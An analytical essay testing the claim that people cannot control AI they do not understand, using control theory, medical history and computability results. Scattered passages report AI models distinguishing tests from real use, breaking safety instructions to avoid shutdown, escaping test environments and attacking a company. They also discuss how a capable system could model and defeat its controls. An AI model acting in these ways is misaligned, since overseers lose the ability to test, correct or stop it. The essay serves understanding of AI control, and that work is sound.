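# Can humanity control AI systems it does not fully understand? The claim and its "inflection point" argument for urgency

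## The claim that we cannot control what we do not understand

In April 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said in a TED talk that people cannot control artificial intelligence (AI) if they do not understand it. Suleyman had worked on AI for almost 15 years. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google acquired in 2014, and later Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. His claim is a short version of an argument that many AI developers, researchers and officials now make. They argue that companies are building increasingly capable systems whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, and that people may be running out of time to decide how to control them.

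Suleyman (2024) built the talk around a question from his six-year-old nephew, Caspian, who was playing with the chatbot Pi and asked what an AI is. Suleyman answered that it was clever software that had read most of the open internet and could talk about anything. Caspian said that made it like a person. Suleyman had stock replies to that (AI is a general-purpose technology like printing or steam, or a tool that makes people more productive), but they struck him as defensive, and he decided that people in his field seldom confront what they are creating.

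He then argued, in two sentences, that humanity has reached "an inflection point", that it is heading for "something that we are all struggling to describe", and that "we cannot control what we don't understand". His remedy was to describe AI better. He said that metaphors, mental models and names matter, and that the people who build AI should be able to tell anyone, even a six-year-old, what it is. He suggested calling it "a new digital species". He did not ask for laboratory research into how AI systems work, and one remark points away from such research. He said that calling AI mainly maths or code is like calling humans mainly carbon and water, which is true but misses the point.

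### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Something new is coming, unlike any earlier invention.
2. We struggle to describe it.
3. What we do not understand, we cannot control.
4. The time to act is now.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that evidence about AI can support or undermine. Premise 3 is a general law. If it is true, it holds for steam engines and medicines as well as for AI, so the history of other technologies can be used to test it. Premise 4 is about timing.

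The argument does not quite connect premise 2, which is about describing, to premise 3, which is about understanding. A person can do either without the other. A patient can describe a headache exactly without knowing its cause, and a physicist can understand a transistor but fail to explain it to a child. A good metaphor might therefore solve the problem of description without improving understanding.

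The argument for urgency also assumes that control will be harder to get later. Without that assumption, the first three premises imply only that people do not yet control the new thing, not that they must act now. The phrase "inflection point" introduces the assumption, because in speeches it means a moment after which the future is hard to change. Suleyman's timing was loose. He spoke of a path of 10, 20 or 30 years, and told Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that it would be five to ten years before people had to confront AI that improves itself without oversight, but that they should start talking about it now.

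Ignorance can also be a reason to hold back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early risk adopting measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed. Someone who accepts that AI is new and poorly understood could still favor either acting early or waiting, so premise 4 needs its own support.

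### The species metaphor and its critics

Suleyman asked the audience not to take the metaphor too literally and called it just an analogy. By the end of the talk he had withdrawn it, saying that AI is a reflection of everything people have made and so "it isn't a new species at all". He also described AI as, in some senses, not even new. This is in tension with premise 1, because near the start he had asked what it means to make something fundamentally different from any earlier invention.

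Anderson asked whether a problem might unfold within an hour, since a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds. Suleyman replied that there was no evidence for anything of the kind, but he granted that the question exposed a weakness in describing AI as a species. Animals reproduce without anyone's permission, whereas he thought AI systems would replicate themselves only if engineers designed them to, and that the ability was very unlikely to emerge by accident.

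McKay criticized the metaphor in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, a commentary on the technology site Maginative. He found it overextended because it suggests an autonomy and self-determination that AI lacks. He argued that AI systems, however sophisticated, remain tools that work inside a framework people crafted. He did think the image useful as a provocation, and he asked in passing how people feel about keeping another species under their control. Suleyman had rejected the word "tool" because tools are entirely subject to human control, and he thought AI was not. The two therefore disagree about control as much as about words. The Oxford Internet Institute has described a version of the tool view that avoids this disagreement by recommending that AI stay firmly under human control, which leaves open whether it will.

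Suleyman stood by the metaphor that October in a Masters of Scale conversation, *Is AI a new species?* He said that people always struggle to find a metaphor for a new technology, and that this one "frames the question of containment in the correct way", partly because it brings to mind things nobody wants.

By 2026, Suleyman was warning against creating an AI species. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) attacks the way Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its Claude models. The constitution leaves open whether Claude might have moral status. Suleyman insists that AIs are not conscious, have no innate preferences and are "internally hollow". He argues that training them to think otherwise would create "a synthetic species" that expects freedoms and rights, and that controlling such a system "may well be impossible". Suleyman heads Microsoft AI and is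 not a neutral party. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and that Suleyman has said Microsoft wants to eliminate what it pays Anthropic for models.

Some of his views have stayed the same. In 2024 he already named self-replication as an ability to step back from, and in an August 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes, he wanted AI built for people and "not to be a digital person". But his tone towards lifelike AI has changed a good deal. In the talk he credited AIs with personality and creativity and looked forward to companions, confidants and friends. In the 2026 essay he calls them "sequence completion engines", close to the maths-and-code description he had dismissed.

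The reasoning about control has also changed, which matters more for the argument. In the 2024 argument, the danger came from people's failure to understand the system, while in the 2026 argument it comes from what developers train the system to say and expect about itself. On the newer view, a company could understand its model perfectly and still lose control of it. The evidence for this is thin. Suleyman cites the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, then asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that they had feelings and rights. As far as his account goes, the attack involved no such belief, so that part of his case is a thought experiment.

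The neuroscientist Anil Seth had already disputed Suleyman's claim that the arrival of AI that seems conscious is inevitable. In a reply that Fortune (2025) reported, Seth agreed that it was something to avoid but called it "a design choice". McKay likewise assumed that developers design and adjust what their systems do. How far that is true depends on how training works.

### How training produces a program that nobody wrote

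Payroll software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as withholding 20 per cent of each salary as tax. If the payslips are wrong, someone can find the line of code responsible and change it. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no such line for most of what it does.

The model is a neural network: a very large calculation in which layers of simple units, called neurons, pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Developers start with weights that are more or less random, so the first outputs are nonsense. They then show the model a piece of text with the next word missing and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.)

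Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability *p* of 0.2. A common measure of the error is *L* = −ln *p*, here about 1.61. Calculus shows, for every weight *w*, how much the error would change if that weight grew slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.25 as a result, the error falls to about 1.39. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text; Suleyman put it in 2024 at more than eight trillion words in a single month of training for the most advanced systems. Further rounds of training then reward the kinds of answers that developers want.

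No one writes a rule about France, grammar, or when to refuse a request. Whatever works as such a rule is spread across billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Seth is right that developers make choices, and they can push a model hard towards or away from a given manner of speaking. But they choose how to train the model and then have to look at how it behaves. McKay's picture of a meticulously crafted framework fits the training procedure much better than it fits the result.

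People who hold a model's weights can see all of its arithmetic. In a 2023 passage in Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's researchers said that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, neuron by neuron, but do not understand why those operations produce the behaviour they see. One reason is that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs.

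OpenAI's researchers tried to get round this by training small models in which they forced most of the weights to be zero. They could then isolate the part of a model that handles one narrow task in the programming language Python, which is to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A handful of components recorded which mark had opened the text, ignored what came in between, and copied the same type to the end. This fragment still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the fragment's few connections. The researchers did explain this behaviour, but the task is simple, the models are far smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

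### Three levels of understanding

"We don't understand AI" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from people switching between these meanings. A farmer with a sheepdog is a useful comparison.

The farmer knows which whistles and rewards were used to train the dog, and how many months the training took. For a language model, the equivalent is knowing the training data, objective and procedure. Developers know most of this, but outsiders know much less because companies keep a good deal of it private.

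The farmer also knows how the dog behaves, for example that it circles left on one whistle and is nervous around cattle. Developers get this kind of knowledge about a model by testing it and watching it in use. They have plenty of it, but it is incomplete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, as a dog might behave well only while the farmer is looking.

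The farmer has no idea what happens inside the dog's brain when it hears the whistle. The counterpart in a model is its mechanism, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its mechanism. Mechanism is the level at which AI is least understood, and it is usually what people have in mind when they call a model a black box.

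Many recent models also write out their reasoning as they work on a problem, in text that people can read. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, so it is safer to treat it as behaviour, often very informative, than as a direct view of the mechanism. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, instead lists it among interpretability methods, but warns that it helps only if the reasoning is faithful and legible. OpenAI's researchers find it useful for spotting deception but call full reliance on it "a brittle strategy".

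### What control consists of

Control here means that people can steer a system, correct it and stop it, even when it would otherwise act differently. The last condition matters most. A dog that walks beside its owner only because it wants to is not yet under control in this sense, because the owner couldn't stop it from chasing a rabbit.

Steering means telling a system what to do, as when a shepherd whistles to send a sheepdog left or a user asks a model to summarise a contract. Correcting means training the dog further so that it stops nipping sheep, or retraining a model after users discover that it invents references. Stopping means calling the dog off mid-chase, or shutting down an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools) before it finishes deleting files. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a chatbot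 may follow most instructions while its developers fail for months to train out a bad habit.

There are two broad ways to control an AI system. Alignment means making the system's aims match what its developers or users intend, as with a dog that has no wish to chase sheep. Containment means limiting what the system can reach or do, whatever its aims, as with a fence around the dog's field or a computer with no internet connection. They require different knowledge. To build the fence, the farmer must know how high the dog can jump, but need not know why it wants to get out. Before trusting the dog off the lead, the farmer needs to know whether it wants to chase sheep. Good behaviour inside the fence is some evidence that it doesn't, but weaker evidence than it seems if the dog has simply learned where the fence is.

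Ordinary failures of control are common, and people usually recover from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" more strongly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones.

### A strong and a weak reading of the law

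Given these definitions, premise 3 can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that control requires full understanding, while the weak reading is that control becomes less dependable as understanding decreases.

One counterexample would refute the strong reading. If "understanding" includes knowing the mechanism, sheepdogs seem to be one, since people have directed dogs for thousands of years without knowing how their neurons work. A defender can fairly reply that the claim covers only systems more capable than the people in charge of them, and that dogs are not evidence about those. But this reply gives up the general law, and the narrower claim needs an argument based on what is special about AI.

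The weak reading describes a tendency, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Testing it requires comparing cases to see whether control holds up better, and in stranger circumstances, where people understand more. It also allows that stronger barriers, closer monitoring or several overlapping safeguards may partly make up for ignorance. But it does not establish urgency, because it does not specify whether control declines gradually as understanding decreases or collapses at some level of capability. Society can live with a good deal of ignorance in the first case, as it does elsewhere, but not in the second.

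Suleyman's sentence states the strong form of the claim, but his other remarks fit only the weak form. He told Anderson that engineers could design AI systems so that they cannot replicate themselves. If engineers can do that reliably for systems that nobody fully understands, the strong form is false. And even an apt metaphor could hardly give us full understanding.

### How widely people now hold the claim

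Two and a half years after the talk, the claim has become almost commonplace. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a September column for the news site Axios, that the people building the most advanced systems concede that they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". "Fully" qualifies both "control" and "understand", which brings this closer to the weak reading, since partial understanding could still give partial control. VandeHei and Allen also report that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

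The people the columnists quote are more guarded than that summary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that no one fully understands the *consequences* of very capable AI, which is a remark about society rather than the inner workings of a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, was describing training when he said that developers do not design a model's specific behaviours and are instead "sort of growing it". The columnists themselves added the claim that ignorance causes poor control; neither Altman nor Mallen says this. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, comes closest. He wrote that alignment auditing, the search of a trained model for unwanted aims or behaviour, is "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

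António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar claim in July 2026, when the UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," he said in a release from the United Nations (2026). He was talking about governments and the understanding a report can give them, which is evidence on what AI does and whom it affects, not knowledge of the internal workings of AI models. The panel also declared an inflection point, but on different grounds from Suleyman's, citing the speed of adoption, the automation of mental work, and the concentration of the technology in few hands. It did find that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI are lacking, but it based this on AI systems' behaviour, such as laboratory cases in which they broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

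Some people who make the claim have worked on the problem inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who co-wrote the work on quotation marks with five others, spoke at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. He warned that leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never assigned, according to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). His warning is about alignment, and it would apply even if the companies' containment were excellent.

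## Steam governors and anaesthetics: technologies controlled before they were understood

Premise 3 applies to older machines too, so the steam engine is a fair test of it. From 1788 James Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a device that keeps an engine's speed roughly steady. The engine turned a spindle from which two heavy balls hung on arms. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened again. By 1868 more than 75,000 governors were in use in England, according to *Feedback Control*, a University of Illinois lecture. That year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first successful mathematical account of why some of them failed to keep the speed steady.

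The engine builders had made every part and could explain what each one did, but they could not predict how the parts would move together. Watt's governor let the engine run slightly faster under a light load than under a heavy one. Some governors also "hunted", meaning that the engine raced, slowed too far, and raced again. The astronomer George Biddell Airy worked on hunting in 1840 and arrived at an equation he could not solve.

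Maxwell's *On Governors* dealt with both faults. He classed Watt's device as only a "moderator". If the driving power *P* exceeds the resistance *R*, and the moderator adds resistance *F* for each unit of excess speed, the engine settles at (*P* − *R*)/*F* above its normal speed. A true governor moves a separate piece that keeps adding resistance while the engine runs too fast, so the speed returns to normal whatever the load, within the machine's limits.

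True governors, however, could make a machine's speed oscillate instead of settling. Maxwell described one, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, with adjustable regulating power. Increasing the power made the corrections faster, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell calculated the limit at which this began and showed that it could be raised by hanging a weight in a viscous liquid to damp the swings. He noted that the oil in a machine's bearings had a similar effect, so many machines needed no special damper. He wrote that inventors "naturally confine their attention" to the way they mean a machine to act. Some builders had probably relied on lubricating oil for stability without knowing it.

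Maxwell's theory did not cover everything engineers were building. He found two conditions necessary for the stability of two combined governors but could not show that they were sufficient, and he noted that people had already built and used the combination. Ivan Vyshnegradskii analysed hunting in 1876 without knowing of Maxwell's work (The Science Bookstore, *An Early and Significant Paper in the History of Information Theory*, 2012). Edward Routh found the general test for stability in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found it independently in 1895.

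### A worked example

A simple model shows how much a controller's designer has to know. Let *x* be an engine's speed and *u* the opening of its steam valve:

*x*′ = −*ax* + *bu* + *d*

The dash means "rate of change". The number *a* measures how quickly the engine loses speed on its own, *b* how strongly steam drives it, and *d* is a constant push from everything else, such as the load. The controller compares the speed with a target *r* and turns the valve at a rate proportional to the error:

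*u*′ = *k*(*r* − *x*)

The valve stops moving only when *x* = *r*, so if the engine settles at all, it settles at the target. To see whether it does, differentiate the first equation and substitute the second:

*x*″ + *ax*′ + *bk*(*x* − *r*) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with *bk* as the stiffness and *a* as the friction. If both are positive, the weight comes to rest. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the values of *a*, *b* or *d*, only that the engine slows down when left alone and that more steam makes it go faster.

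Real valves take time to move. Suppose the actual opening *w* follows the commanded opening *u* with a lag *T*, so that *Tw*′ = *u* − *w*, and *w* replaces *u* in the first equation. Disturbances now grow or shrink like *e*^(*st*), where *s* is any root of

*Ts*³ + (1 + *aT*)*s*² + *as* + *bk* = 0

They die away only if every root has a negative real part. With *a*, *T* and *bk* all positive, Routh's test reduces this to

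*bk* < *a*(1 + *aT*)/*T*

With *a* = *T* = *k* = 1, the limit on *b* is 2.

| *b* | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x* oscillates, each peak about 36 per cent as high as the last, and settles at *r* |
| 2 | *x* oscillates for ever at the same height |
| 3 | *x* oscillates, each peak about 60 per cent higher than the last |
| −1 | *x* runs away from *r* without turning back |

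At *b* = 3 the controller keeps turning the valve to correct an error that steam already on its way would have fixed, so it overshoots by more each time. Maxwell's condition for Jenkin's governor is the same inequality with different symbols. He writes the lag as *B*/*Y*, where *B* is the inertia of the moving piece and *Y* is the viscosity that damps it. A thicker liquid helped because it increased *Y* and so shortened the lag.

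So the designer needed to know the sign of *b* and an upper bound on it. A designer who knows that *a* and *T* are about 1, and only that *b* lies somewhere between 0 and 5, can set *k* = 0.2 and be safe over the whole range. The drawback of not knowing *b* more precisely is that the engine recovers slowly if *b* turns out to be small. The governor can also be less accurate. If *d* grows steadily at a rate *c*, the speed ends up *c*/(*bk*) away from the target, and a cautiously small *k* widens that gap.

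The bound is also easy to miss, because a designer who leaves out the lag will conclude that any positive *k* works. Experience will seem to confirm this until someone increases *k* or fits the governor to a more powerful engine. The makers of hunting governors ran into roughly this problem.

### Anaesthesia and aspirin

Doctors first used anaesthetics knowing what the drugs did to a patient but not how they did it. In October 1846 William Morton, a dentist, showed surgeons in Boston that ether vapour could keep a patient insensible through an operation. Within a year or so the London physician John Snow had measured how the strength of the vapour varied with temperature, built inhalers to control it, and described the stages of anaesthesia by signs that anyone at the bedside could see. Doctors could then adjust the depth of anaesthesia by giving more or less vapour, and could usually end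 it by taking the vapour away, since most patients then woke.

Trial and error could miss serious dangers, as it did with chloroform, which came into use in 1847. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died under it while a surgeon removed a toenail. Doctors argued for decades over whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. In 1889 a commission in Hyderabad concluded from animal experiments that it stopped the breathing, which encouraged anaesthetists to pay less attention to the pulse. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in cats that chloroform could throw the heart into a fatal, uncoordinated quiver, and that the danger was greatest when the anaesthesia was light and adrenaline was in the blood. Sixty years of use had not revealed that an anaesthetist who gave as little chloroform as possible, to be careful, could be raising the risk.

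Theories of how anaesthetics work have done less to make anaesthesia safer than one might expect. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that substances which dissolve more readily in oil make stronger anaesthetics. This rule predicts potency well, but it led researchers to look for the explanation in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later evidence points mostly to proteins, including receptors that quieten nerve cells. Researchers still disagree about how these effects produce unconsciousness. Meanwhile anaesthesia has become far safer, largely because of oxygen monitors, training, checklists and better drugs.

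Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, but nobody knew how the drug worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and inflammation. A 1995 crystal structure showed in detail how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes them. Doctors already knew before Vane's discovery that aspirin could make the stomach bleed. His work explained why, since prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining.

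Doctors dealt with another of aspirin's harms without such an explanation. Around 1980, studies linked aspirin, given to children with flu or chickenpox, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Health authorities warned parents and cases fell sharply, though nobody has fully explained the link. Knowing how a drug works can also mislead researchers. Once biologists knew that the enzyme comes in two main forms, Merck developed Vioxx to block the one involved in inflammation and spare the one that protects the stomach. Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older drugs, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it increased heart attacks and strokes. The reasoning from mechanism was sound but incomplete, and researchers found the omission only by testing how the drug behaved in patients.

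These cases refute the strong reading of premise 3, that control requires full understanding. They fit the weak reading well, because control without theory worked in familiar conditions but failed at points nobody could have identified in advance, such as when a governor was turned up too high or a patient was anaesthetised too lightly.

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain writes that people who accept a machine's correct answers without looking for the theory behind them "accrue intellectual debt". He compares this to a programmer's shortcut that someone must later fix. Drugs are one of his examples, and he thinks machine learning will add greatly to the debt. A single debt may be worth carrying, but Zittrain worries about what happens when debts interact. If pharmacists stock 100 drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows, there are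 4,950 pairs to test for bad combinations and 161,700 sets of three. Knowing the mechanisms would make most of those tests unnecessary. AI systems that act on one another's outputs raise the same problem, because testing each one alone does not show how they will interact.

### What the theorems on regulation prove

Some mathematical results seem to support premise 3 much more directly than history does. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws on two of them to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

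W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Under this law, if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Suppose a system faces nine possible disturbances and its regulator has three possible responses. Each response can bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, so three responses can bring at most three disturbances there. The nine disturbances therefore lead to at least three different outcomes.

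This is a limit on how many responses a controller has, and it does not require anyone to know why the disturbances occur. The second condition also matters, because an off switch violates it. Turning a machine off leads to much the same outcome whatever the machine was about to do, so a controller who can tolerate a stopped machine can manage with few responses, if the switch works.

The title of the second result, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), sounds like premise 3 in mathematical form. The paper considers a system that produces events *S*, a regulator that produces events *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. It calls a regulator optimal if it makes *Z* as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, a number that is larger the more widely the outcomes scatter. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event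 *s* in ways that led to two different outcomes, it could make *Z* more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to *s* must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator picks its response as a function of *S*, and they call such a function a model of the system.

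The proof shows less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the paper may have the most misleading title and abstract of any mathematics paper he has come across. He objects that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and that a device that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

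Later work has tried to repair the theorem. Wentworth shows that a regulator must store a model if it chooses optimally, stores as little information as possible, and has to remember what it has seen until later information determines which of many different tasks it faces. This is the most interesting of these results for AI, since people overseeing a general-purpose system do not know in advance which decisions they will face. But the model is only a set of probabilities about the system's state, and does not describe how the system works. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, and the paper treats them as belonging to the observer as much as to the regulator.

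A simpler difficulty with using any of these theorems to support premise 3 is that they concern what the regulator contains, while premise 3 concerns what people understand. A governor could be a model of its engine in Conant and Ashby's sense even if nobody could do the mathematics. Similarly, a company might control one AI system with another that nobody understands either, although it would need some reason to trust the second.

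The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is much firmer. In its original form it covers linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. If a controller works from the measured error and must bring it to zero even when the system's parameters shift a little, it has to contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances. In the worked example, a constant push follows the rule *d*′ = 0, and when the error is zero the controller follows the matching rule, *u*′ = 0. A steadily growing push follows a different rule, which the controller does not contain, so some error remains. The designer has to anticipate the right kind of disturbance, but does not need to know the values of *a* and *b* as long as they keep the system stable. A controller that only has to keep the error small does not need this copy. *The Algorithmic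 Regulator* (2025) describes extensions to non-linear systems, which need further conditions.

### Safety without full understanding

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can follow the same path as engines and drugs. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they dispute that capability must turn into power, meaning the ability to change the world. They want people to concentrate on preventing that step, and are sceptical that alignment can be the main safeguard.

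Most of their tools come from other branches of engineering. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a set threshold. The cybersecurity principle of "least privilege" gives each system only the access its task requires. They also want people to audit systems before use, monitor them during use, and make their actions reversible where possible. Hardly any of this requires an explanation of what happens inside a model, though people need some knowledge of its behaviour to set a circuit breaker's threshold, as they did to use the governor.

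They expect institutions to provide much of the control, and self-driving cars are their best example. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, had a worse safety record, and fell behind largely because it lost its licence. They concede that institutions were less effective with social media, where harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. The comparison suggests that ordinary safeguards work best where failures are visible and someone can be held responsible. Anaesthesia had a similar advantage, because a death on the operating table is hard to overlook.

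The optimism also assumes that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who themselves use AI. On that assumption, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem". They say that people trying to detect deception have advantages, including the ability to examine a system's internals, and that the value of this ability depends partly on investment in interpretability. Understanding is therefore still one of several safeguards in their approach.

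Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since stressed, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue for making society more resilient to misuse and admit that the transition will not be smooth by default. After AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis that control is enough to limit the risk without alignment.

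### An engine does not try to beat its governor

The obvious objection to this comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a steam engine or ether, might model the mechanisms that control it and act to defeat them. It might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

In the worked example, the version with the lag and *b* = 1 is stable, and the controller cancels a constant push on the engine, so the push has no lasting effect. But if the push varies smoothly between +1 and −1, completing a cycle every 8.4 units of time, the speed swings by about 2.7 in each direction. With the controller disconnected, the same push would move it by only about 0.8. Someone who knew the controller's settings could therefore use the controller to shake the engine more than three times as hard as the push would alone. The bound that makes the system stable does not prevent this,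 and a designer who had seen only steady loads would have no reason to expect it.

Conant and Ashby's theorem has a similar gap. They describe the system as the regulator's "opponent", but assume that the system produces events with fixed or slowly changing probabilities. That assumption fails if the opponent adapts to the regulator.

This can happen even if a system does not model its controller or intend anything. Doctors were using penicillin widely in the 1940s, before anyone knew exactly how it killed bacteria, and within a few years resistant strains were common in hospitals. The drug had killed the susceptible bacteria and left the resistant ones to multiply. Developers who train away every bad behaviour their tests detect may likewise be left with the behaviours their tests miss.

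Still, the reply proves less than people sometimes think. Banks limit fraud by people whose minds they cannot read, and least privilege was designed with hostile users in mind. A control is more useful against an adversary if it does not depend on the adversary's aims. But these methods were developed against people of roughly the same ability as the defenders, so applying them to AI depends heavily on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption about relative capability.

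It also applies to some AI systems much more than others. Like a boiler, a model that sorts invoices and has no access to anything else is very unlikely to outwit its controls. An agent is more likely to do so if it can work out how people are checking it and has something to gain by evading those checks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to be given access to important decisions only after it performs reliably in less important ones. That safeguard weakens if the system can tell the important decisions from the others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

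Premise 3 is therefore false as a law about everything people build. A narrower version is that people cannot control a system they do not understand if it can anticipate what they will do. The history of engines and medicines does not refute this version, because neither could anticipate its controllers. The narrower version still needs its own support, which some computer scientists have looked for in proofs that certain questions about programs are undecidable.

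## Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained

The most extreme version of the narrower claim is that control is impossible in principle, however much people learn. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues this for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument starts from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Roman Yampolskiy has made a broader case that also covers whether AI can be explained.

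These arguments tend to conflate three claims: that no general method can check every program for safety, that nobody can perfectly explain an advanced AI's decisions, and that nobody can control such a system well enough. The first is a theorem, and the second holds for some possible systems if "perfectly" is defined strictly enough, but neither implies the third.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. A program could, for example, try all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with every power *n* above 2, and stop if it finds that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*. It would be a few lines long, and any programmer could understand all of them. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. Until then, nobody could have known for certain whether this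 program would stop.

Running it would not have settled the matter, because a program that has not stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no other method can settle every such case. Suppose someone had a procedure, Halts(*P*, *x*), that always worked out correctly whether program *P* stops on input *x*. A program is itself a piece of text, so one program can serve as another's input. It would then be easy to write a program called Contrary, which takes any program *P* and does this:

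1. Work out Halts(*P*, *P*).
2. If the answer is yes, loop for ever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure answers it correctly for every input, even on a faster or more advanced computer.

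### From halting to harm

To get from halting to safety, Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always works out whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*. A controller could use it to block harmful programs and allow the rest. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I* and has two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
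2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that hurts people.

*T* runs in isolation, so the first step hurts nobody. The second step runs only if the first finishes, so HaltHarm hurts people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* halts on *I*. Since *T* and *I* can be anything, this would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist. If *T* is the Fermat search, a checker would have to prove Fermat's last theorem to declare the program harmless.

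The argument also applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. This covers whether a program ever prints the letter X, but not how long its code is, because length is a property of the text. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends results of this kind to a program's observable behaviour, including operations that are not part of its output.

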